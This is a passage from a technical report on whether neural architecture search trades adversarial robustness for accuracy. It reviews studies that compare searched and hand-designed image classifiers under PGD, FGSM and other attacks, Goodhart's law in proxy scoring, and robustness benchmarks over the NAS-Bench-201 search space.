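With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature disagrees with the weak ones. These make up about 5% of inputs without an attack, when the weak features are nearly always right, and about 95% under attack, when the weak features are nearly always wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so avoiding errors on these inputs in clean data adds 19 times as many errors under attack.

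Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images are not like this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 54 apart on the 0–255 scale, while the usual attack can change each value by at most 8. They found similar gaps in three other image collections, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

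They then proved that with such gaps, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The artificial task does not meet this condition because its classes overlap.

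The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to train one. The classifier depends on the distance to every possible image of a class, and a training set contains only some of those images. In practice, Yang and colleagues still saw a trade-off. With standard training, their CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against 10-step PGD at ε = 8. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 83.5% and raised robust accuracy to 43.5%.

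They blame the training methods, whose networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout to TRADES, a robust training method, raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They suggest that architecture search might also help, but did not try it.

Both papers study trained classifiers, not the choice of architecture, so neither determines the sign of ρ. Even if real images have many weak features, ρ could be close to zero, because standard training might lead every design in a search space to rely on those features equally. It would be negative only if the more accurate designs relied on them more. Even if Yang and colleagues are right that a robust and accurate classifier exists, ρ could be negative among networks with standard training, because that training does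 not optimize for robustness.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) is closer to the question because it compares 18 ImageNet classifiers with different designs. The more accurate ones could be fooled with smaller changes to the image. For one measure of the change needed, the fitted curve falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the networks were not a random sample from one search space, so the trend may reflect other differences between them.

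### Goodhart's law and noisy scores

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the better-known version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's law can apply twice in architecture search, because a proxy score stands in for accuracy, and accuracy often stands in for everything else people want from a network.

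*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which matter most here. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing errors that happened to raise the score. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual cases where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were before. The space with broken designs is a simple example, since the positive correlation disappears among the designs a search would pick.

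Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the regressional kind. If a score is the true value X plus independent noise N, and both are normal with an average of 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \text{score}]=\text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

The fraction of the winner's apparent lead that is real equals the square of the correlation between score and true value. For the complete 12-epoch runs in NAS-Bench-201, that correlation was 0.91, and 0.91² is 0.83. If the score from such a run behaves like final accuracy plus independent noise, about 17% of the winner's apparent lead is luck.

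Noise in the score that is unrelated to S reduces the search's side effect on S. With ρ = −0.3 and 1,000 designs, ranking by the 12-epoch score instead of final accuracy changes the expected S from −0.97 to −0.88. The search is worse at finding accurate designs, so it also lowers S less.

But the noise may be related to S. Suppose that final accuracy and robustness are uncorrelated, but that designs whose short-run scores overstate their final accuracy tend to be easier to attack, so that the noise has a correlation of −0.5 with S (an invented figure). The 12-epoch score then has a correlation of −0.21 with S, and the winner's expected S is −0.67. With a worse proxy, whose correlation with final accuracy is only 0.75, the expected S is −1.07. So a search can select against robustness even when robustness is uncorrelated with final accuracy, because the effect depends on the correlation between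 S and the score used to rank designs.

Gao and colleagues also tested very strong selection. A language model wrote many answers to each prompt, and a reward model, a network that scores answers, picked the one with the highest score. They had trained this reward model on the scores of a larger one, which they treated as the truth. As the number of answers grew, in one experiment to 60,000, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, so something else must have caused it.

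One candidate is heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the noise is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, that correlation can become negative.

Their main results assume that the noise is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the noise are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the noise, the correlation between the goal and the measure still vanishes at the highest values of the measure, but the goal keeps improving as the measure rises. They call this "benign". They also construct a case with heavy-tailed noise that depends on the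 goal, in which pushing the measure up drives the goal to its minimum.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so extreme errors of this kind are impossible when a search ranks designs by accuracy, even if it measures accuracy after only a short training run. Some training-free scores have no upper limit, which makes them riskier to maximize.

### Adding a second objective

A search can add robustness to its objective in the same three ways as efficiency: with a weighted sum, a constraint or a Pareto front. These can pick different designs from the same candidates. Here are four invented ones:

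| Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 30% |
| 2 | 92% | 34% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 48% |

A weighted sum ranks designs by w × clean accuracy + (1 − w) × robust accuracy. With equal weights, the four designs score 62, 63, 69 and 67.5, so Design 3 wins. With w = 0.8, Design 1 wins. Design 2 never wins, because Design 1 beats it whenever w is above 0.67 and Design 3 beats it whenever w is below 0.8. Yet someone might well prefer Design 2 to Design 1, since its robust accuracy is four points higher and its clean accuracy is two points lower.

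Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, add that people have to tune the weights by hand, that the method works poorly when objectives have very different scales, and that its results tend to cluster in a small part of the Pareto front. The MnasNet reward, which is accuracy times a power of latency, has the same basic form because its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of accuracy and latency.

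A constrained search sets a minimum for one objective and maximizes the other. If robust accuracy must be at least 33%, Design 2 wins. Raising the minimum to 35% makes Design 3 the winner and lowers clean accuracy by four points. Robust accuracy above the minimum doesn't affect the choice, so at 33% the 16 extra points that Design 3 offers make no difference. Someone also has to choose a sensible minimum before knowing which designs the space contains.

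The Pareto front consists of Designs 1, 2 and 3. Design 4 is not on it because Design 3 is better on both objectives. The front includes the compromise that the weighted sum missed, but someone still has to choose a design from it. If the scores are noisy, some designs will be on the front by luck.

Moving along a Pareto front of accuracy and robustness always means gaining on one and losing on the other, because the front excludes every design that another beats on both. A front can therefore suggest that accuracy and robustness conflict even when they are positively correlated over the whole design space.

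The jointly normal model gives a rough price for the second objective. If a search over 1,000 designs gives standardized A and S equal weight, the winner's expected value on each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\times 3.24$$

With ρ = 0, the winner is 2.29 standard deviations above average on both accuracy and S. That is 0.95 standard deviations less accuracy and 2.29 more S than the winner of a search on accuracy alone. Both values are 2.61 with ρ = 0.3 and 1.92 with ρ = −0.3, so the search can find designs well above average on both even when ρ is negative.

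All three methods ignore any property that nobody has added to the search, and adding one objective can harm another property. Suppose that accuracy is uncorrelated with both calibration and robustness, but calibration and robustness have a correlation of −0.3. A search on accuracy alone leaves expected calibration at the average for the search space, while a search over 1,000 designs that weights accuracy and robustness equally makes it worse by an expected 0.69 standard deviations.

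## Searched networks compared with hand-designed ones

Theory doesn't settle whether accurate designs tend to be more or less robust, so researchers have to measure real networks. The simplest way is to run the same attacks on networks from published searches and on well-known hand-designed ones. In the two main comparisons, the searched networks usually did worse. The search itself probably caused only part of the gap.

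### Weak and strong attacks

*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared searched and hand-designed networks, all with standard training, on four image datasets. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for two attacks, both limited to ε = 8. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every colour value by the full 8 in one step, while PGD takes 10 steps of size 2.

| Network | Designed by | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM | PGD |
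|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | people | 93.48 | 52.43 | 24.27 |
| ResNet-50 | people | 94.38 | 50.05 | 23.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | people | 94.76 | 50.94 | 24.06 |
| DenseNet-169 | people | 94.74 | 53.53 | 26.21 |
| VGG-16 | people | 94.07 | 52.42 | 20.03 |
| DARTS | search | 97.03 | 58.53 | 7.09 |
| P-DARTS | search | 97.12 | 58.67 | 9.31 |
| PC-DARTS | search | 97.05 | 60.55 | 9.84 |
| NSGA-Net | search | 96.94 | 66.08 | 11.10 |
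| ProxylessNAS | search | 97.92 | 51.73 | 3.22 |

Every searched network is more accurate than every hand-designed one on clean images and less accurate under PGD, an adversarial attack. DARTS is 3.5 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images and 17 points less accurate under PGD. AutoPGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, gave a similar gap (6.10% accuracy for DARTS and 23.13% for ResNet-18).

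Under FGSM, the order mostly reverses, with four of the five searched networks ahead of all the hand-designed ones. FGSM is a poor measure of robustness because it uses the gradient only once, at the original image. If the gradient changes direction a short distance away, one big step can miss images the network would misclassify, which several small steps would reach.

The same pattern holds on CIFAR-100 but not on the other two datasets. On a set of 8,189 flower photographs in 102 classes, VGG-16 had the highest PGD accuracy (27.59%), but DARTS came second (19.29%), ahead of both ResNets and both DenseNets. On ImageNet, Devaguptapu and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five. By that measure, ProxylessNAS had 6.48% accuracy under PGD, compared with 4.68% for ResNet-50 and 10.46% for DenseNet-169. EfficientNet-B4 had the highest accuracy,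 at 16.99%. Its basic design came from a search, and its developers then enlarged it by a fixed rule. The team's conclusion that hand-designed networks are more robust on ImageNet therefore holds only when comparing the best network of each kind and excluding the EfficientNets.

The PGD accuracies on CIFAR-10 are also surprisingly high for standard training. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues' network had 0% accuracy under a similar attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked pretrained networks that their developers had found by evolution and released. At ε = 8, PGD and a closely related attack reduced the networks' accuracy to below 0.25%, much as such attacks do with hand-designed networks.

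The nearest thing to a recent replication gave the same result. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) trained an NSGA-Net design from scratch ten times, without adversarial training. Its accuracy averaged 39.73% under FGSM and 0.00% under 20-step PGD, while Devaguptapu and colleagues had measured 66.08% and 11.10% for a network from the same search. An attack that reduces every network's accuracy to zero can't rank them. A gap like the one between 24% and 7% may therefore depend on details of the training and the attack as well as on the design.

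### What the random cells isolate

Devaguptapu and colleagues also built four networks from randomly picked cells in the DARTS search space. These had the same available operations, number of cells (20) and training procedure as the DARTS network. The main difference was that their cells had not been selected for accuracy.

The random networks averaged 95.57% accuracy on clean data and 14.47% under PGD, where the spread was 4.70 points. DARTS was 7.4 points below their PGD average. If both figures are typical, the search accounts for 7.4 of the 17.2 points that separate DARTS from ResNet-18, and the remaining 9.8 must come from other factors, such as the search space, the training or the size of the networks.

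By the definition used here, this is selection against robustness, but the evidence is thin. The three searched networks from the DARTS family average 8.7% accuracy under PGD, 5.7 points below the random ones. If the reported spread is a standard deviation, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors, but with only three searched networks and four random ones, it could still be due to chance.

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search methods are at fault, not the search space. Their figures support only the claim about the methods, because the random cells were also about ten points worse than ResNet-18.

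Their other argument for the search space comes from an ensemble. They built several small networks from a total of 20 random cells and trained a small extra network to combine the outputs. The ensemble's accuracy under PGD was 21.68%, close to that of the hand-designed networks, and its clean accuracy fell to 93.77%. But the small networks were shallower than DARTS, and each trained for only a share of the usual 600 epochs, so the gain may come from either of those changes rather than from combining the networks.

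### Five kinds of attack

Pang and colleagues compared seven hand-designed networks with networks from ten search methods, one of which was a random pick from the search space. They trained every network the same way, for 600 epochs, so that differences in training would not skew the comparison. The gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 nearly closed, with ResNet reaching 96.6% and DARTS 97.0%.

The team first tested evasion, using PGD to try to change the network's answer on each of 1,000 test images to a particular wrong class. In the easy version, this was the class to which the network gave the second-highest probability, and in the hard version, the lowest. Against the searched networks on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in the easy version and more than 75% in the hard one. It tended to succeed less often against the hand-designed networks on all three image collections.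 The gap narrowed as the team raised ε, because the attack then succeeded nearly every time on both kinds of network.

Pang and colleagues also counted how many networks were vulnerable on each image. At ε = 4, attacks succeeded on seven searched networks for more than 300 of the 1,000 images, compared with fewer than 10 images for seven hand-designed networks. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because attacks had to succeed on every hand-designed network but only some of the searched ones.

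The other four tests also went against the searched networks:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Result for searched networks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | gives some training images random labels | with 20% of CIFAR-100 relabelled, they lost about 4 points more accuracy than hand-designed ones |
| Backdoor | alters the network so that a small pattern added to any image triggers a chosen answer | on CIFAR-10, nearly 100% success against most of them, at a cost of under 3 points of clean accuracy |
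| Copying | trains another network to imitate the answers | copies matched their predictions more closely |
| Membership inference | guesses whether an image was in the training data | on CIFAR-100, the average AUC was over 0.05 higher, while hand-designed networks were close to 0.5 (pure guessing) |

The size of the copying effect depended on the copy's architecture. When the copy was a DenseNet, its mismatch with the original (measured by cross-entropy) was 1.245 if the original was also a DenseNet and 1.050 if it was ENAS, a searched network. When the copy was a ResNet, the mismatch was between 1.259 and 1.288 for all four originals tested.

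In the backdoor and membership tests, the searched networks gave similar results, while the randomly picked one gave different results. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness comes from the features that searches select. The comparison is suggestive, but a single random method is weak evidence about the average design in the space.

The evasion attack, PGD, was also short. It ran for three steps in the easy version and seven in the hard one, with five random restarts. A network that takes 20 steps to fool would count as resistant in this test, so the success rate partly measures how quickly the attack works. A longer attack might succeed equally often against searched and hand-designed networks.

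### The fast-learner explanation

Pang and colleagues trace the weakness to searches judging candidates early in training, as DARTS does with its one-step approximation. A design that learns quickly then scores better than one that starts slowly, even if both would end up equally accurate.

They argue that fast learners tend to have two features. One is a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes little when the weights change a little. Formally, there is a small number K such that for any two settings of the weights, θ and θ′,

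$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')\|\le K\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

The other is low gradient variance. Training estimates the gradient from a few images at a time, and if g is such an estimate, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\|g-\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2\right]$$

When this is low, different images call for similar changes to the weights. Both features make each training step more reliable.

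The team's measurements fit this part of the argument. In plots, the loss around the trained weights was flatter for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet. Before training, the searched networks had less than a hundredth of the gradient variance of the hand-designed ones.

If the loss is smooth as a function of the image as well as the weights, the gradient remains a good guide as the image changes. PGD then wastes fewer steps and soon reaches an image that the network misclassifies. Low gradient variance also helps attackers who have to estimate the gradient, according to the paper.

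This is the weakest step. Pang and colleagues offer a proof that if the loss is smooth in the weights, it is also smooth in the image. The theorem is about how fast the gradient changes, but the proof assumes a limit on the gradient's size and derives only another limit on its size. A small gradient would make a network harder to attack, because small changes to the image would barely raise the loss. The team also plotted the loss around sample images, and it looked smoother for searched networks. However, the plots follow only two random directions, while an attacker picks the worst direction among thousands.

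Pang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that favouring networks that learn quickly leads to wide, shallow cells. They add that it also leads to more skip connections, which let gradients pass through unchanged. To test whether these features matter, they modified DARTS by making its cell deeper, replacing its skip connections with convolutions, or doing both.

| Cell | Attack success, easy version (%) | Attack success, hard version (%) |
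|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Deeper | 88.3 | 72.7 |
| Skips replaced | 93.0 | 75.0 |
| Both changes | 82.0 | 65.6 |

This is the paper's best evidence, because it comes from deliberately changing the design rather than comparing networks that differ in many ways. It shows that the shape of the cell affects how well a short attack works, but not that smoothness is the reason or that early judging produced the shape. Both changes also made the network more vulnerable to poisoning, which is a drawback of the advice to build deeper cells.

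AmoebaNet, one of the ten methods, provides a rough check on whether judging candidates early in training is the main cause of the vulnerability. It comes from Real and colleagues' evolutionary search, which trained each candidate for 25 epochs. If early judging were the main cause, AmoebaNet should be clearly less vulnerable than DARTS. Pang and colleagues instead report that the searched networks are similarly vulnerable, as one would expect if the cause were something they share, such as similar search spaces.

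### Does a smooth loss help the attacker or the defender?

Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, start from the opposite premise, that a smooth loss around the image is a sign of a robust network. Their search penalizes designs whose loss is strongly curved there (a later section covers how it works). The reasoning uses an approximation for a small change δ to an image x:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

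g is now the gradient with respect to the image, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Mok and colleagues cite a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the highest loss an attacker can reach rises with the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the most curved direction.

Smoothness alone doesn't determine robustness, because the slope of the loss matters too. In a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the loss initially rises by 0.05 per unit of change to the image, and an attacker can change the image by 8. With no curvature, the attacker can raise the loss by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. With a curvature of 0.02, the rise is 0.4 + ½ × 0.02 × 8² = 1.04, so if two networks have the same slope, the smoother one is safer. But a loss with no curvature and a slope of 0.2 rises by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, more than either.

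The two premises can both be true. Mok and colleagues consider how bad the worst nearby image is, while Pang and colleagues consider how easily an attacker finds it. A bumpy loss can keep a gradient attack from finding the harmful images without removing them. A stronger attack would still find them, and the network would no longer appear robust.

If the fast-learner explanation is right, searched networks have gradients that stay accurate over longer distances, so FGSM's single large step should work especially well on them. Devaguptapu and colleagues found the reverse for four of their five searched networks. Mok and colleagues gave all their networks the same 600-epoch standard training and found no consistent difference between searched and hand-designed ones. Accuracy under FGSM was 50.56% for DARTS and 54.51% for P-DARTS, which are searched, and 50.71% for ResNet-18 and 45.51% for DenseNet-121,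 which are hand-designed. These results count against the explanation, at least as an account of attacks in general.

The evidence for AdvRush's premise is also limited, because Mok and colleagues reported only one attack, FGSM, for networks with standard training. AdvRush's network kept 55.91% accuracy under that attack, the best of the seven they compared, but the NSGA-Net results show that a good FGSM result can mean little. Mok and colleagues also analysed 12 designs from the DARTS search space and saw no clear link between a cell's width or depth and its robustness. The more robust cells tended to have fewer skip connections and pooling operations, which partly agrees with what Pang and colleagues found.

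Pang and colleagues also tested the networks with a black-box attack called NES, in which the attacker can see a network's output probabilities but not its weights. The attacker estimates the gradient at each step by comparing the outputs at up to 400 points around the current image. The searched networks were again more vulnerable, especially in the hard version. Comparing points across a neighbourhood averages out small bumps in the loss, so it is less likely that the hand-designed networks did well only because their exact gradients were misleading.

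But NES still follows an estimated gradient, and a smoother loss makes that estimate more accurate. The result could therefore mean either that searched networks have more harmful images nearby or that those images are easier to find. A much longer attack, or one that uses no gradients at all, would better distinguish these explanations.

### A conflicting result on privacy

Another team repeated one of Pang and colleagues' five tests, membership inference, and found the opposite. Privacy is not one of this report's three properties, but the disagreement shows how much such comparisons depend on the set-up.

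*On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared ten hand-designed networks with networks from ten search methods, again including a random pick. In one of its five settings, the attacker sees the network's output probabilities and practises on a similar network trained on other data. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten searched networks leaked less about their training data in this setting than every hand-designed one. The searched networks also tended to leak less when the attacker saw only the predicted label, as in Pang and colleagues' study.

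Huang and colleagues blame the earlier result on biased sampling. They say that Pang and colleagues' published code tests the attack on images that the network classifies with very high confidence, and that these images don't represent the whole dataset.

Their own comparison has a different problem. Five of the ten searched networks had not finished learning their training images, so they had less information about those images to leak. Membership inference works best on networks that do much better on their training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, this gap was 34 percentage points for ResNet and 10 for DARTS. Adding the gap to test accuracy gives training accuracy, which was 100% for ResNet but only 80% for DARTS and 66% for ENAS.

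The other five had learned almost all of them. Their gaps were between 19 and 24 points, compared with 22 to 46 for the hand-designed networks, so a smaller difference remains without the unfinished networks. All these networks were trained on only 15,000 images, and their test accuracies ranged from 54% to 81%. Pang and colleagues' networks scored above 95%, and the result might differ at that accuracy.

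The two teams disagree on whether searched networks are worse overall, but they agree more about which designs leak. Huang and colleagues measured 2,678 of the most accurate designs in the DARTS search space and found that the attacker's AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. In ten of these designs, they then changed up to four edges in the cells that shrink the image. The average AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.786, and test accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.6%. In further tests, wider networks tended to leak more and deeper ones less. For the one design whose loss they plotted, changes that made the loss flatter around the trained weights also made it leak more, which fits Pang and colleagues' account of what makes a design vulnerable.

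### Other differences between the networks

Differences in training are the most obvious alternative explanation for the results of the first comparison. Devaguptapu and colleagues either used networks that other researchers had already trained or trained networks until they reached the published accuracy, so the training recipes varied. Mok and colleagues trained all their networks with the same recipe. The table compares the two studies' results for the same two designs, with standard training and ε = 8.

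| Study | ResNet-18, clean (%) | DARTS, clean (%) | ResNet-18, FGSM (%) | DARTS, FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devaguptapu and colleagues | 93.48 | 97.03 | 52.43 | 58.53 |
| Mok and colleagues | 95.84 | 97.46 | 50.71 | 50.56 |

With equal training, DARTS loses more than half of its lead on clean images and all of its lead under FGSM. Nobody has published the same check for the PGD gap with these two networks in either study. Pang and colleagues used equal training, which makes it less likely that the training recipe explains everything, but their short attacks measure something slightly different.

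How images are prepared can also matter. Many networks first subtract the average colour and divide by the standard deviation. Valentim and colleagues (2022) warn that such steps can enlarge the attacker's changes before they reach the first layer. Networks from different developers often use different preparation steps.

The networks also differ in size, with 11.2 million weights in ResNet-18 and 3.3 million in DARTS. On ImageNet, Devaguptapu and colleagues found that larger members of a family were usually more robust, up to about 20 million weights in the EfficientNet family. For example, PGD accuracy was 2.41% for ResNet-18 and 4.68% for the larger ResNet-50. Size could therefore explain some of the gap between DARTS and ResNet-18, but not why the random cells did better than DARTS, since they had fewer weights on average (2.7 million).

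The number of searched networks also overstates how many are independent. Six of Pang and colleagues' nine actual searches use gradient-based methods like DARTS, and most of the networks come from similar search spaces, so a weakness in those spaces would affect nearly all of them. Only the randomly picked designs address this, and there were very few.

Almost all these results are for standard training, which leaves any network easy to fool. Mok and colleagues found that after adversarial training, DARTS had 46.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, compared with 43.22% for ResNet-18. The PGD results above are a poor basis for choosing between a searched design and a hand-designed one if the network will be adversarially trained.

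## Robustness measured across a whole search space

All 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201 were trained the same way and differ only in the cell, which removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons of famous networks. Once every network's robustness has been recorded, researchers can look up what any search would have found and missed. Two teams have built such records, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, and their results are very different.

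### Standard training

For each design, Jung and colleagues attacked one network trained on each of three image datasets, 19,398 networks in all. They used FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD with 100 steps, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to an image and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. The researchers ran each attack at several perturbation sizes between ε = 0.1 and ε = 8.

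How networks rank by robustness depends on the test. Networks that resist an attack at one strength tend to resist it at others, but their ranking changes more between different attacks. A network's rank by accuracy on one kind of corruption, such as noise, is mostly unrelated to its rank on another, such as blur.

Cell design still greatly affects robustness, even among networks of the same size. The 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions all have the same number of weights, but their CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over all the attacks, ranges from about 21% to 40%. Network size can't explain this difference, though it might explain the one between DARTS and ResNet-18. In the 20 best designs, the edges 1→3 and 1→4 never carry a convolution, and most of the 20 place one convolution after another.

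The team then ran four search methods on CIFAR-10, ranking designs either by clean accuracy or by accuracy under FGSM at ε = 1. One method, local search, starts from a random design, scores every design that differs from it on one edge, moves to the best, and repeats this until no neighbour is better. The table gives averages over 100 runs for three of the four methods, with all attacks at ε = 1.

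| Method | Score used | Clean (%) | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD | Square | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | clean | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 | 56.90 |
| Local search | FGSM | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 | 56.57 |
| Evolution | clean | 94.53 | 63.30 | 40.23 | 18.11 | 68.92 | 56.21 |
| Evolution | FGSM | 93.77 | 68.82 | 47.99 | 22.59 | 69.20 | 56.11 |
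| Random search | clean | 94.22 | 63.38 | 40.09 | 17.84 | 68.40 | 55.60 |
| Random search | FGSM | 93.57 | 67.25 | 46.15 | 20.93 | 68.44 | 55.10 |
| Best value in the space | | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 | 58.55 |

When local search selects networks by FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy, clean accuracy falls by 0.79 points and accuracy under PGD, an attack not used in the search, rises by 7.10 points. But accuracy falls by 0.12 points under Square Attack and by 0.33 points on corrupted images, so the selected networks resist gradient-based attacks better without being more robust in general. Jung and colleagues' conclusion that robustness to all the attacks improves is therefore too strong.

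The PGD figures also overstate the networks' robustness. AutoPGD at the same attack size leaves them with less than half the accuracy they have under PGD. The gain under AutoPGD is 4.44 points, from 18.74% to 23.18%, at an eighth of the usual attack size. Some of that gain may be luck. The search ranked designs by the test accuracy of one trained copy of each, which also supplied every figure in the table, so a design's advantage might shrink in a second trained copy.

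### Neglect or selection against?

The search on clean accuracy missed more robust networks, since another search in the same space found networks with 7 points higher accuracy under PGD. If the networks from the clean-accuracy search were at least as robust as the average design, that search ignored robustness rather than selecting against it, but the search results don't include the average PGD accuracy of all 6,466 designs at ε = 1.

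The indirect evidence suggests that searches neglect robustness rather than sacrifice it for accuracy. Wu and colleagues calculated a weak positive rank correlation (0.322) between clean and PGD accuracy in Jung and colleagues' data, though at ε = 8. Local search also found networks that were 0.43 points more accurate on clean images and 1.08 points more accurate under PGD than those found by random search.

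Neither fact is conclusive, because a positive correlation over the whole space can come from bad designs that do poorly on everything. Among the best designs, accuracy and robustness do conflict, and the last 0.8 points of clean accuracy come with a loss of about 7 points of accuracy under PGD. The search probably doesn't select for robustness over the space as a whole, and near the top it favors clean accuracy at the expense of robustness.

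The values in the bottom row of the table belong to different networks, so the row overstates how robust an accurate network can be. Local search on clean accuracy averages 94.65%, so it must usually find the most accurate network or one very close to it. The networks it finds average only 18.74% under AutoPGD. The network that reaches 54.02% under AutoPGD must be a different one, and it may be much less accurate on clean images.

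### Adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained all 6,466 designs again, this time on images altered by 7-step PGD at ε = 8. Training every design once on one image collection took about 34 hours on 350 GPUs. Three runs on each of three collections used about 107,000 GPU-hours and produced about 58,000 networks. Gambella and colleagues describe the resulting dataset, NAS-RobBench-201, as a common framework for evaluating future searches for robust networks.

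The rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8 was 0.985 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.322 after standard training. The team then ran the same kind of search experiment, with 100 runs per method and 150 designs per run.

| Method | Score used | Clean (%) | PGD, ε = 3 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | clean | 79.6 | 69.2 | 47.8 |
| Local search | PGD, ε = 8 | 79.4 | 68.9 | 48.1 |
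| Evolution | clean | 79.1 | 68.8 | 47.6 |
| Evolution | PGD, ε = 8 | 78.9 | 68.6 | 47.8 |
| Random search | clean | 77.9 | 67.6 | 47.0 |
| Random search | PGD, ε = 8 | 77.1 | 67.1 | 47.1 |
| Most robust design | | 79.4 | 69.2 | 48.2 |

Local search on clean accuracy found networks with 47.8% PGD accuracy. Searching on PGD accuracy raised this to 48.1%, close to the 48.2% of the most robust design in the space. At the smaller attack size, the clean-accuracy search did slightly better than the PGD search. The search method mattered more than the score, since random search finished about a percentage point below local search at ε = 8 with either score.

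Here, a search on clean accuracy alone improves robustness almost as much as a search that scores robustness. By this report's definitions, the clean-accuracy search still neglects robustness, but only by 0.3 points, and there is no sign that it selects against robustness.

However, a search that can't find accurate networks won't find robust ones either. DARTS, which had already collapsed in this space under standard training, chose a cell with 33.2% clean accuracy and 21.3% PGD accuracy, both far below random search.

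These PGD figures are also more trustworthy than the ones for standard training. Wu and colleagues selected the most robust design for each number of zero operations from none to four, and also tested these five designs with Square Attack. At ε = 3, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most about 0.1 points for four of the designs and by about 1 point for the fifth. After standard training, the gap had been tens of points.

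### What training changes

A plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes robustness something the network learns. Standard training doesn't reward resistance to attacks, so any resistance is a side effect of the network's design. When the training data includes altered images, designs that learn well should do well on both altered and unaltered images. The ten most robust designs fit this account. They use 3×3 convolutions, the operation with the most weights, on most edges, and usually have a skip connection on edge 1→4.

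Wu and colleagues also compared rankings across the two kinds of training:

| Accuracy after standard training | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.970 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 0.937 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 0.382 |

Someone who plans to use adversarial training could therefore search on clean accuracy after standard training, which takes less compute, and still expect to find a design near the top. PGD accuracy after standard training would be a much worse guide.

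Part of the gap between 0.985 and 0.322 comes from the attack rather than the training, though. PGD at ε = 8 can push networks with standard training close to zero accuracy, which leaves little difference between them to rank. Under FGSM at ε = 8, the correlation with clean accuracy after standard training is 0.891. The search results at ε = 1 are therefore better evidence of a conflict under standard training than the correlation of 0.322.

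Valentim and colleagues object that adversarial training hides what the architecture contributes to robustness. The objection is fair if the goal is to learn which designs are robust by nature, but it matters less to someone choosing a network to use where attacks are likely. That person would need adversarial training anyway, because local search on FGSM accuracy found networks that still misclassify more than three quarters of images under AutoPGD at ε = 1.

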